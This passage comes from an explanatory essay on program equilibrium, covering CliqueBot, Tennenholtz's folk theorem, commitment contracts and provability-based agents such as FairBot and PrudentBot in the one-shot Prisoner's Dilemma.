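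That definition excludes the evil problems, but defenders of causal decision theory could use it to exclude Newcomb's problem as well. They already hold that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational agent who finds the closed box empty did the best it could. *Problematic Problems for TDT* acknowledges the parallel. Whether the parallel holds depends on what an agent's choice can affect, which the two sides already disagreed about.

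The best program to build depends on the world it will run in. If Omega is likely to simulate TDT agents, a TDT agent would gain by rewriting itself as a different kind of agent, although TDT's supporters had hoped it would never need to. The new agent would do better only until Omega began to simulate it. A builder therefore has to estimate which problems the program will meet, and can't get that estimate from the source code of a single world.

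## Which outcomes can programs sustain once each can read the other?

Sometimes a program's environment consists mainly of a second program, whose author also has to guess what it will run against. The two authors are then playing a game in which the moves are programs. This game has stable outcomes that the original game lacks, including mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Programs as moves

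A program game starts from an ordinary game, called the base game. Each player submits a program without seeing the other's. Each program then receives the other's source code and returns a move, and the players get the payoffs that the base game assigns to those moves.

Let *u*<sub>1</sub>(*p*, *q*) and *u*<sub>2</sub>(*p*, *q*) be the payoffs when player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*. The pair (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone:

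- *u*<sub>1</sub>(*p*, *q*) ≥ *u*<sub>1</sub>(*p*′, *q*) for every program *p*′ that player 1 could submit, and
- *u*<sub>2</sub>(*p*, *q*) ≥ *u*<sub>2</sub>(*p*, *q*′) for every program *q*′ that player 2 could submit.

The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The definition needs a payoff for every pair of programs, so the rules must deal with programs that never stop. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, and gives anyone who submits a faulty program a worse payoff than any in the base game. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions another option, treating a program that never stops as having defected.

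Programs can still sustain any equilibrium of the base game in fixed moves. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, the players can submit programs that ignore their input and return the equilibrium moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.

A second equilibrium uses a program now known as CliqueBot:

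```
def clique_bot(rival_source):
    if rival_source == my_source:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The program gets `my_source` by the quine trick. Suppose player 1 submits CliqueBot. With the payoffs used so far, player 2 has these options:

| Player 2 submits | CliqueBot returns | Player 2's program returns | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | C | C | 2 |
| another program that cooperates | D | C | 0 |
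| another program that defects | D | D | 1 |

CliqueBot is each player's best choice when the other player submits it, so two copies are in equilibrium and both players get 2. In the base game, a player facing a cooperator could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. Here, a program that defects against CliqueBot must have a different text, so CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with it. CliqueBot also avoids the endless loop of two programs running each other, because it compares texts instead of running its rival.

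### A program that people kept reinventing

Preston McAfee described a program like CliqueBot in an unpublished paper in 1984. Howard found the idea independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and learned of McAfee's paper just before going to press. Howard started from Binmore's suggestion of players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. The paper includes a working BASIC program that uses the quine trick to compare a rival's text with its own.

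Howard called the strategy MIRROR and imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other once. With five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each defector gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each copy of MIRROR gets 2 points against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

Ariel Rubinstein discussed such programs again in 1998. Tennenholtz got the idea from software agents that act for people on the Internet, and traced it to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

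In 2009 Slepnev proposed a variant that doesn't require identical programs:

```
def main(rival_source):
    if rival_source starts with PREFIX:
        return "C"
    return anything_else(rival_source)
```

PREFIX is the text of `main`. Programs that start with it can contain anything in `anything_else` and will still cooperate with each other. Nothing after the prefix can undo this, because `main` returns before the later code runs. A program that redefines "C" as "D" in its opening line doesn't start with PREFIX, so it gets no cooperation by this route.

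Slepnev first thought that every author would add the prefix because it had no downside. A reader pointed out that it does have one, since a program with the prefix can't defect against another program that has it. If a rival's `anything_else` cooperates with a program that lacks the prefix, that program can defect and get 3, but if `anything_else` always defects, a program without the prefix gets at most 1.

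### Responding to programs instead of moves

People often describe conditional cooperation as "I'll cooperate if you do". Taken literally, this rule may not determine what happens. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. If two players instead promise to match each other's move, more than one outcome fits both promises.

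In 1971, Nigel Howard proposed an early solution that arranges conditional strategies in levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes these levels. At the first, both players choose moves. At the second, one player instead chooses a rule for responding to the other's move. At the third, the other player chooses a rule for responding to such rules. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium from the third level up, but the players also have to settle which level they are playing at and which of them responds to the other.

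Program games need no levels, because each program responds to the other's text, which exists before either program moves. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by hiring someone tougher. This is not circular, because a flexible lawyer only needs to know what kind of lawyer the other side has hired.

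### The folk theorem

CliqueBot cooperates with a copy of itself and punishes every other program. The same design can sustain many other outcomes, and the number depends on how severely a player can punish a rival.

A player's punishment level is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to, even if they know the other's strategy and reply as well as possible. Both players' strategies may be random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment level is 1, because a player can get at most 1 when the other always defects.

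Tennenholtz proved that a pair of payoffs results from some program equilibrium if the players can get those payoffs by each choosing moves independently with fixed probabilities, and neither payoff is below that player's punishment level. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that was widely known among them before anyone published it.

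The proof for two players starts with any pair of strategies that meets the conditions. Both players submit the same program, which contains both strategies and both punishments. The program compares the rival's source with its own. If they differ, it returns the punishment for that rival. If they match, it returns its own player's part of the chosen pair, so two copies carry out the chosen strategies. A player who submits anything else gets at most their punishment level, which is no better than what the chosen pair gives them.

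With two players the converse also holds, so every equilibrium gives each player at least their punishment level. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a strategy that guarantees this level whatever the rival does. A player who gets less can gain by submitting a program that ignores its input and returns that strategy, so the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium.

In Tennenholtz's version, each program returns probabilities over its moves, and the move is drawn afterwards. A rival that reads the source therefore learns the probabilities but not the move. This matters in games such as matching pennies, where a rival that could predict a punisher's move would win.

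The sustainable outcomes can be very unequal. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit this program:

```
def unequal(role, rival_source):
    if rival_source != my_source:
        return "D"
    if role == "row":
        return "C" with probability 0.6, otherwise "D"
    return "C"
```

The column player always cooperates, while the row player defects 40% of the time. Row gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and Column gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. If Column switched to any other program, Row's program would defect every time and leave Column with at most 1. Row would also get at most 1 by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

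In this game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. If Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, Row gets 1 − *p* + 2*q* and Column gets 1 − *q* + 2*p*. Both payoffs are at least 1 exactly when neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. Programs can sustain every such pair of probabilities, from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

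The first half of the proof also works with more than two players, since all the others can punish the one whose text differs. The converse, that every equilibrium gives each player at least their punishment level, is harder. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, note that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't rule out equilibria in which a player gets less. Their own model, which has contracts instead of programs, rules out such equilibria by letting a player sign a contract that leaves all moves open, then choose a move after seeing what the others have committed to.

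### Outcomes that need a shared coin

Independent randomising isn't always enough. Kalai and colleagues use this game, in which each player can fight or relinquish:

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The best outcome that treats both players equally is to toss a coin for who relinquishes, which gives each of them 5 on average. If they randomise separately, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and the best they can do is to each fight with probability 5/8, which gives each of them 3⅛ on average.

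Kalai and colleagues let the players randomize jointly without a mediator. Each player submits a lottery over outcomes, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two lotteries match, the players add their numbers and drop the whole part of the sum, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result selects an outcome from the lottery. As long as one player picks a number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the other player can't influence the odds. If the lotteries differ, each player uses their fallback move, chosen to hold the other to the punishment level.

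In a two-player game, this method lets the players sustain every outcome that gives each of them at least their punishment level, including outcomes that need a shared coin. Each player can also still choose to play the base game without any commitment.

A program that could read its rival's number before choosing its own could rig the result. Kalai and colleagues prevent this by limiting the available commitments. In a program game, each program could instead accept only rivals whose text differs from its own only in one number, written out in full.

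### Contracts that refer to each other

Tennenholtz's players submit the same text even if they have different roles. Peters and Szentes studied contracts that can differ and still refer to each other. One of their examples is a Pennsylvania tax law that exempts workers who live in another state if that state has a reciprocal agreement. But whether the other state's law is reciprocal depends on whether it exempts residents of states with reciprocal laws, and so on without end.

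Their solution gives every text a code number and uses a template in which *x* marks the blank: "Cooperate if the rival's contract is the text you get by writing the number *x* into the blank of text number *x*. Otherwise defect." Writing the template's own number into the blank, much as in the proof of Kleene's recursion theorem, produces a contract that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

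With one blank for each player, the method produces different contracts that refer to each other. Row's contract can specify one move and Column's another, each with its own punishment, and each can still detect any change in the other's text. Peters and Szentes proved that an outcome in fixed moves is sustainable exactly when every player gets at least their punishment level, which they also define for fixed moves.

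Peters and Szentes were mainly interested in players with private information. In the published version of their paper (2012), they show that such players generally can't sustain every outcome that a central mediator could arrange. One difficulty is that a player's choice of contract may reveal what the player knows, and the other contracts can respond to it.

### One extra space

Cooperation that depends on identical text breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one author adds a comment to the program, the original version will defect against it. The altered version will defect too, so both players get 1 instead of 2, even though the programs work the same way. Howard had noticed that extra spaces have the same effect. A population of self-recognising programs could split into many almost identical types, each of which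 cooperates only with its own copies.

Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then differ in everything else and still cooperate. In 2000 Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that recognises similar programs as well as exact copies. PREFIX also tolerates differences. But for all these methods, the programmers must agree in advance on a subroutine, a test of similarity or a prefix.

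One might want a program that cooperates with every program that behaves in a certain way, however that behavior is coded. Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm for checking this. Peters and Szentes claim that their contracts can still depend on such behavior, because the contracts only have to be expressible in arithmetic and needn't be computable.

This claim is too strong if it covers every contract in their language. For any statement of arithmetic, we can write a new contract that behaves like a given contract if the statement is true and does the opposite if it is false. A contract that recognised all equivalents of the given contract would cooperate with the new contract exactly when the statement is true. It would therefore define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible in the 1930s.

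An agent with a halting oracle can check whether two ordinary programs that always stop behave identically. It asks the oracle whether a search for an input on which they differ would ever stop. But the agent itself isn't an ordinary program, so two of these agents can't use this method on each other. FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its rival will cooperate with it.

### Which program should a player submit?

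The folk theorem allows many equilibria, so an author who knows the rules, the payoffs and every possible program still doesn't know whether the rival will submit CliqueBot, `unequal` or a program that always defects. If two authors aim for different equilibria, their programs will usually punish each other.

Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, in which a sale takes place only if buyer and seller sign the same one. A buyer and seller who don't talk first would probably sign different contracts. Talking gives them a good chance of agreeing, even if they make no binding promises, but it is less likely to be enough if each prefers a different contract.

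Another game from the same paper shows the conflict. Two players want one indivisible item, and each can insist or yield:

| | Insist | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Yield** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

A player who insists with probability 0.6 holds the other to 1.2, since insisting is then worth 0.4 × 3 and yielding 0.6 × 2. Suppose each player submits a program that gives the item to Row or one that gives it to Column. Each program carries out its plan if it meets its own copy, and otherwise insists with probability 0.6. The choice between programs is then a game itself:

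| | Column submits "Row gets it" | Column submits "Column gets it" |
|---|---|---|
| **Row submits "Row gets it"** | 3, 2 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| **Row submits "Column gets it"** | 1.2, 1.2 | 2, 3 |

As in the base game, both players want to agree, but each prefers a different agreement. Reading each other's programs makes disagreement less harmful but does not resolve this conflict. A program that accepts either plan would avoid disagreement, but a rival who expected such a program would demand the item.

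Thomas Schelling used the term **focal points** for options that people choose because they stand out. Slepnev suggested that authors who can't communicate could use the alphabetically first text that works as a prefix. This is a good answer if they are all equally happy with any prefix. In the game above, the outcomes that stand out are "Row gets it" and "Column gets it", and they stand out equally.

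To split the value of an item fairly, Kalai and colleagues propose a contract under which each player secretly writes 1 or 2. If the numbers match, Row gets the item, and otherwise Column does. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability gets 2.5 on average, whatever the other player writes.

What counts as fair is less clear when the payoffs differ. Suppose we double all of Column's payoffs, which changes only their units. The payoffs become 3 for Row and 4 for Column if Row gets the item, and 2 for Row and 6 for Column if Column gets it. A program that makes the two payoffs as equal as possible would now give Row the item every time.

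Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that avoids this problem. The players choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. Doubling Column's payoffs doubles every product, so a fair coin is still the outcome under this rule. But other rules also avoid the problem and give different answers in less symmetrical games. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a designer could offer only commitments with fair outcomes. The designer would then have to choose a rule.

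Players who disagree about fairness can still limit their losses. Suppose one program considers 2.5 each fair and meets a rival that always insists on 3. Yielding every time would give the rival its 3, while never yielding would leave both with 0. If the program yields with probability 0.8, it gets 1.6 and the rival gets 2.4, less than the 2.5 the rival would have got by accepting the fair contract. This discourages excessive demands, but both players lose if they sincerely disagree about what is fair.

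**Renegotiation.** Two players could each add a renegotiation clause to the program they would have submitted anyway, instead of agreeing on a fair outcome. The new programs first work out what the two original programs would do. If the result is bad for both players, and both programs contain the clause, they replace it with something better for both. For example, if both original programs would insist, the new ones could toss a shared coin for the item, so that each player gets 2.5 on average instead of 0.

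This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves neither player worse off whatever the original programs would have done. The players don't need to know whether the original programs would have come into conflict, or how they would have resolved it.

But the guarantee assumes that the authors don't change their original programs in response to the clause. Suppose Row's original program always insists. Without the clause, Column would yield and earn 2, because insisting would earn 0. With the clause, insisting earns Column 2.5, so Column insists and Row gets 2.5 instead of 3. The authors also have to agree on what replaces a bad outcome. Row might want to get the item after every clash, while Column wants the reverse. If the programs renegotiate only when their clauses match, the bad outcome stands.

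### Is it still the Prisoner's Dilemma?

A reader objected that Slepnev's 2009 tournament wasn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, because somebody trustworthy has to guarantee that the code a program reads is the code its rival will run. Otherwise, an author could show CliqueBot but run a program that defects. Slepnev agreed that it was a different game, but replied that real agents often know something about each other, so a model in which they know everything is a natural place to start.

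The objection is correct about the players' choice of program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but in the program game, no program is best against every rival. Against CliqueBot, a copy of CliqueBot gets 2 and a program that always defects gets 1. But against a rival that cooperates only with that defecting program, the defector gets 3 and CliqueBot gets at most 1. The usual argument for defection therefore doesn't apply to the choice of a program, and equilibria such as CliqueBot's don't refute that argument.

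Another version of the objection is that two players with the same program are one individual, so there is no game between them. Howard replied that two programs could share only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else, much as twins are separate people. One can also write two programs that recognise each other but not themselves. Each cooperates with the other and defects against a copy of itself, so their cooperation doesn't depend on being identical.

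The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about people who can see each other's intentions. A player might form an intention to cooperate, let the other player see it, and then not act on it. According to the entry, conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for agents, because an agent that runs the strategy as its algorithm can't set it aside at the last moment.

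When the world is a readable program, the text of `world()` shows which programs it calls, so the code that players read is guaranteed to be the code that runs. In other settings, somebody has to provide that guarantee. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions among the "programs" that players can read, and Peters and Szentes assume a legal system that can provide redress if someone breaks a contract.

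## How do different programs come to cooperate by proving things about each other?

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so one extra space in the rival's source ends the cooperation. A program can avoid this weakness by looking for proofs of what its rival will do, whatever the rival's text looks like. FairBot, the simplest program of this kind, cooperates if PA proves that the rival will cooperate with it:

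```
def fair_bot(rival):
    if PA proves "rival(fair_bot) == 'C'":
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

FairBot gets its own source code by the quine trick and uses a halting oracle to check whether a proof exists. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, uses the oracle to keep the theory simple. The oracle's answers are reliable even if the rival uses it too, because FairBot only uses it to check whether a search through PA's proofs would halt, and that search is an ordinary program that doesn't use the oracle.

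### Two FairBots

Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission. For two copies, the argument is the same one that shows `seeker()` returns 1. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can derive □P → P from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and both copies cooperate.

This version relies on the two programs being copies, because one sentence then describes both moves. Barasz and colleagues also give a proof for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA can reason as follows:

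1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot cooperates, so □A → B. Similarly, □B → A.
2. Therefore, if PA proves A and also proves B, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Therefore, if PA proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

This proof doesn't compare the two programs' source code, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms. Suppose one FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, so each program will accept any proof in PA and the five steps still work.

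The result resembles Anatol Rapoport's argument from the 1960s that rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this kind of reasoning superrationality. In Howard's account, a player expects a similar opponent to reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Many decision theorists doubt that similarity is enough to justify cooperating. Each FairBot finds a proof of what the other will do, so it doesn't assume that the two are similar.

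### Why there is no endless regress

Two FairBots cooperate, although one might expect them to defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes the intuition that each program waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither contains an instruction to take a leap of faith, so neither seems able to cooperate first. Duclaux and colleagues describe the expected problem as an infinite regress, in which FairBot would have to prove that FairBot proves that FairBot proves, and so on.

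This is incorrect because a proof about the rival does not have to trace the rival's search step by step. It can use the general fact, evident from the source code, that the search finds any proof that exists. A proof that traced the search would have to contain a record of finding itself, since the search succeeds only when it reaches a proof of cooperation. The standard proof of Löb's theorem shows how the general fact leads to a finite proof of cooperation.

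Let P now be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L that means "if PA proves L, then P". PA can reason about L as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves L. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that it proves L.
2. L means that if PA proves L, then P. Combining this with step 1, PA proves P.
3. If PA proves P, both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate, so P is true.
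4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if PA proves L, then P. This is what L means, so PA has now proved L.
5. PA can check that proof too, so it proves that it proves L. Together with L, this gives P.

Only step 3 is about the programs, and it doesn't follow their searches.

Both programs would defect if neither found a proof that the other cooperates, but PA cannot prove that either FairBot defects. To do so, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of the rival's cooperation, and PA can never prove that a sentence has no proof. Patrick LaVictoire, who announced the work of Barasz and colleagues on LessWrong, explains that a short proof that one program cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does, but nothing similar holds for defection.

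Whether the programs cooperate or defect depends on which move they try to prove. Suppose two programs each cooperate unless PA proves that the other defects. The same argument, with cooperation and defection swapped throughout, shows that both defect.

### Safe but too generous

FairBot cannot be exploited. It cooperates only if PA proves that the rival cooperates with it, and PA is sound, so the rival does then cooperate. FairBot therefore never gets 0, and no rival can get more than 2 against it. Two FairBots already get 2 each, so they are a program equilibrium.

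The proof requires FairBot's proof system to be sound as well as consistent. Suppose FairBot used PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and played against a rival that cooperates only if PA proves that 0 = 1. FairBot would find a proof that this rival cooperates, but the rival would defect, and FairBot would get 0.

The ordinary FairBot has a different fault. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. It gets 2, but it could get 3 by defecting.

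Some people might consider it a virtue that FairBot doesn't take advantage of a trusting opponent. Barasz and colleagues reply that it is too tempting to think of such opponents as people. In their example, someone with a cold must decide whether to stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to reward the virus for not mutating. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict what its host would do and respond to the prediction, or if the host cared about viruses. If the host cared about viruses, the payoffs would no longer be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

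### PrudentBot

A better program should cooperate with FairBot and with itself, defect against CooperateBot, and remain unexploitable. PrudentBot does all of this by adding one check, which uses DefectBot, a program that always defects:

```
def prudent_bot(rival):
    if (PA proves "rival(prudent_bot) == 'C'" and
            PA+1 proves "rival(defect_bot) == 'D'"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
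```

The first check makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason that FairBot is. The second tests whether the rival defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this check because it cooperates with DefectBot and PA+1 proves nothing false. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

FairBot passes the second check only because the check uses PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, but PA+1 can, because it has PA's consistency as an axiom. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

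If both checks used PA, PrudentBot would never find a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. It would therefore defect against FairBot, and against its own copies for the same reason.

Because PrudentBot's second check uses PA+1, the two-program argument applies to PrudentBot and FairBot. PA can check the PA+1 proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PA proves that the second check succeeds. This reduces PrudentBot's rule to FairBot's, which is to cooperate if PA proves that the other program cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both cooperate. Two copies of PrudentBot cooperate in the same way, because PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

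PrudentBot's second check can use a stronger system than PA+1. Suppose the rival is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. Only a system that proves the consistency of PA+1 can prove that this rival defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and both get 1. The two would cooperate if PrudentBot used PA+2 for its second check, which is PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Barasz and colleagues note that a stronger system in the second check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe, since the first check stays the same.

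### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot both choose their moves according to what PA can prove about a rival's moves. Barasz and colleagues call programs of this type modal agents, after modal logic, the branch of logic that uses symbols such as □. A modal agent *X* has a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents *Y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Y*<sub>*n*</sub>. Against any rival *Z*, PA proves that *X* cooperates if and only if

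φ(*Z* cooperates with *X*, *Z* cooperates with *Y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Z* cooperates with *Y*<sub>*n*</sub>).

The formula can contain "and", "or", "not" and □, and every statement about *Z* must be inside a □. An agent with an empty list has rank 0. The agents on the list must have a lower rank than *X*, so that the chain of references comes to an end. FairBot has rank 0 and PrudentBot has rank 1:

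- FairBot's formula is □(*Z* cooperates with FairBot).
- PrudentBot's formula is □(*Z* cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(if PA is consistent, *Z* defects against DefectBot).

The second part of PrudentBot's formula expresses the check in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from PA's consistency.

When two modal agents meet, their formulas form a system of equations. Every circular reference passes through a □, so the fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees exactly one solution. In 2011, Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues tried to find consistent outcomes for strategies that respond directly to each other's moves, but such strategies can have several consistent outcomes or none.

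That the solution is unique also explains why people kept finding FairBot in different forms. Slepnev's original rule of 2010 was to cooperate if one can prove that both players will make the same move. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this rule and a later condition by James Payor are equivalent to FairBot's. For Slepnev's rule, it is enough to show that PA proves that FairBot and its rival make the same move exactly when FairBot cooperates:

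- If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the rival cooperates. PA can then also prove that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so it proves that the moves are the same.
- If PA proves that the moves are the same, it also proves that the rival cooperates if PA can prove that it does, because FairBot would then cooperate and the rival's move would match. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the rival cooperates, so FairBot cooperates.

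PA can carry out both arguments itself, so FairBot satisfies the equation for Slepnev's rule, and that equation has only one solution.

A modal agent also responds only to behaviour. If PA proves that two rivals act identically against every program, a modal agent treats them identically. It does this without a general test for program equivalence, which Rice's theorem rules out. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with exact copies of itself but defects against an equivalent program with different text.

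### Calculating the outcome of a match

To play a match, as Arbital's *Modal combat* explains, we substitute the rival's formula into the agent's and evaluate the solution. This doesn't require searching for proofs. We give every statement a truth value at level 0, then at level 1, and so on, by two rules:

- At level 0, every statement of the form □P counts as true.
- At each higher level, □P counts as true if P was true at all lower levels, and otherwise as false.

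A program's move at each level follows from its formula and these values. A □ statement can change only from true to false. If two successive levels give all □ statements the same values, the programs make the same moves at both levels, so nothing can change afterwards. A match with *m* different □ statements therefore settles by level *m*, and the settled moves are the ones the programs actually make.

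The levels describe hypothetical cases in which some of the systems are inconsistent. At level 0, PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. In reality all these systems are consistent, so we use the values that stop changing as the levels rise. If a move stays the same from level *n* upwards, PA+*n* (PA itself when *n* is 0) proves that the program makes it.

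| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Settled moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |

When FairBot plays against itself, it cooperates at level 0, because "PA proves that FairBot cooperates" counts as true there. Its cooperation at level 0 makes the statement true at level 1, so it cooperates there too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level.

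When FairBot plays DefectBot, the statement "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" counts as true at level 0, so FairBot cooperates there. But DefectBot defects at level 0, so the statement is false from level 1 upwards and FairBot defects. PrudentBot needs PA+1 because PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can't.

**PrudentBot against FairBot.** PrudentBot's second check looks for a proof of "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot". This statement holds at level 0 because PA is inconsistent there, and at every higher level because FairBot defects against DefectBot there. The check therefore always succeeds, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for two FairBots.

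If the second check used PA, it would look for a proof of "FairBot defects against DefectBot", which is false at level 0. So PrudentBot would defect against FairBot from level 1 upwards, and FairBot would defect against PrudentBot from level 2.

**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** The second check now searches for a proof that if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. That statement is true only at level 0, so the check succeeds at levels 0 and 1 and fails from level 2 upwards. PA+2 can therefore prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, but PA+1 cannot.

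An ordinary computer can thus work out how programs with a halting oracle act toward each other. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that does this. According to LaVictoire, before the group had this program they had found nothing better than an agent called Masquerade, which had most of PrudentBot's good properties but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell say in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that the Haskell program is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

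Logicians call such arrangements of levels Kripke frames, and *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* uses them to prove cooperation for Payor's version of FairBot. In 2026 Berns used Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof), to formalise the theory of modal agents whose proofs can be any length. Duclaux and colleagues call this the closest precursor of their own Lean work, which adds limits on proof length.

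### What modal agents cannot do

As with the evil problems, an author can design a rival to target any given program, so no program does best against every rival. This remains true among modal agents, because they can still single out a rival by its behaviour, though not by its text.

Suppose *X* cooperates with some modal agent *W* and *Y* defects against it. Some system PA+*n* is strong enough to prove that *X* cooperates with *W*. A modal agent can be built that cooperates with a program exactly when PA+*n* proves that the program cooperates with *W*. This agent cooperates with *X*, which gets at least 2, and defects against *Y*, which gets at most 1. Another modal agent can cooperate with programs that defect against *W* instead, so that *Y* does better than *X*. So if two modal agents ever act differently against a third, each does better than the other against some modal agent.

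Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its rival cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. They don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they couldn't find a natural definition of "best" that excludes such opponents and is still useful.

JustBot cooperates with a rival if PA proves that the rival cooperates with FairBot. JustBot contains FairBot's text but is a different program, so a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit it. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates and gets 0, while the program defects and gets 3. A modal agent can't do the same, because JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every rival and no modal agent can treat them differently. If it cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate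 with JustBot.

WaitFairBot is a family of programs with a parameter *K*. Each one cooperates if PA+*K* is consistent and proves that the rival cooperates with it. PA+*K* is always consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. PA therefore cannot prove that WaitFairBot cooperates, so FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against it. WaitFairBot then has no proof that they cooperate, so it defects too.

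A FairBot that used PA+(*K*+1) would cooperate with this WaitFairBot but not with the one with parameter *K*+1. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for all large enough *K*. This is because a modal agent's formula is finite, so it can distinguish only finitely many levels.

A reader of LaVictoire's post suggested that a program should cooperate by default with very long programs if its search for a proof fails. LaVictoire replied that this would reward programs for making themselves unpredictable and then defecting. For any modal agent, there are two similar programs, a WaitFairBot and a WaitDefectBot, that the agent cannot tell apart, although it should cooperate with only one of them. Another reader worried that a program would then defect against any sufficiently smarter program. LaVictoire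 disagreed, because a more powerful program can act on simple proofs when it finds them and use its stronger systems only when it doesn't. Weaker programs can then predict its response and cooperate.

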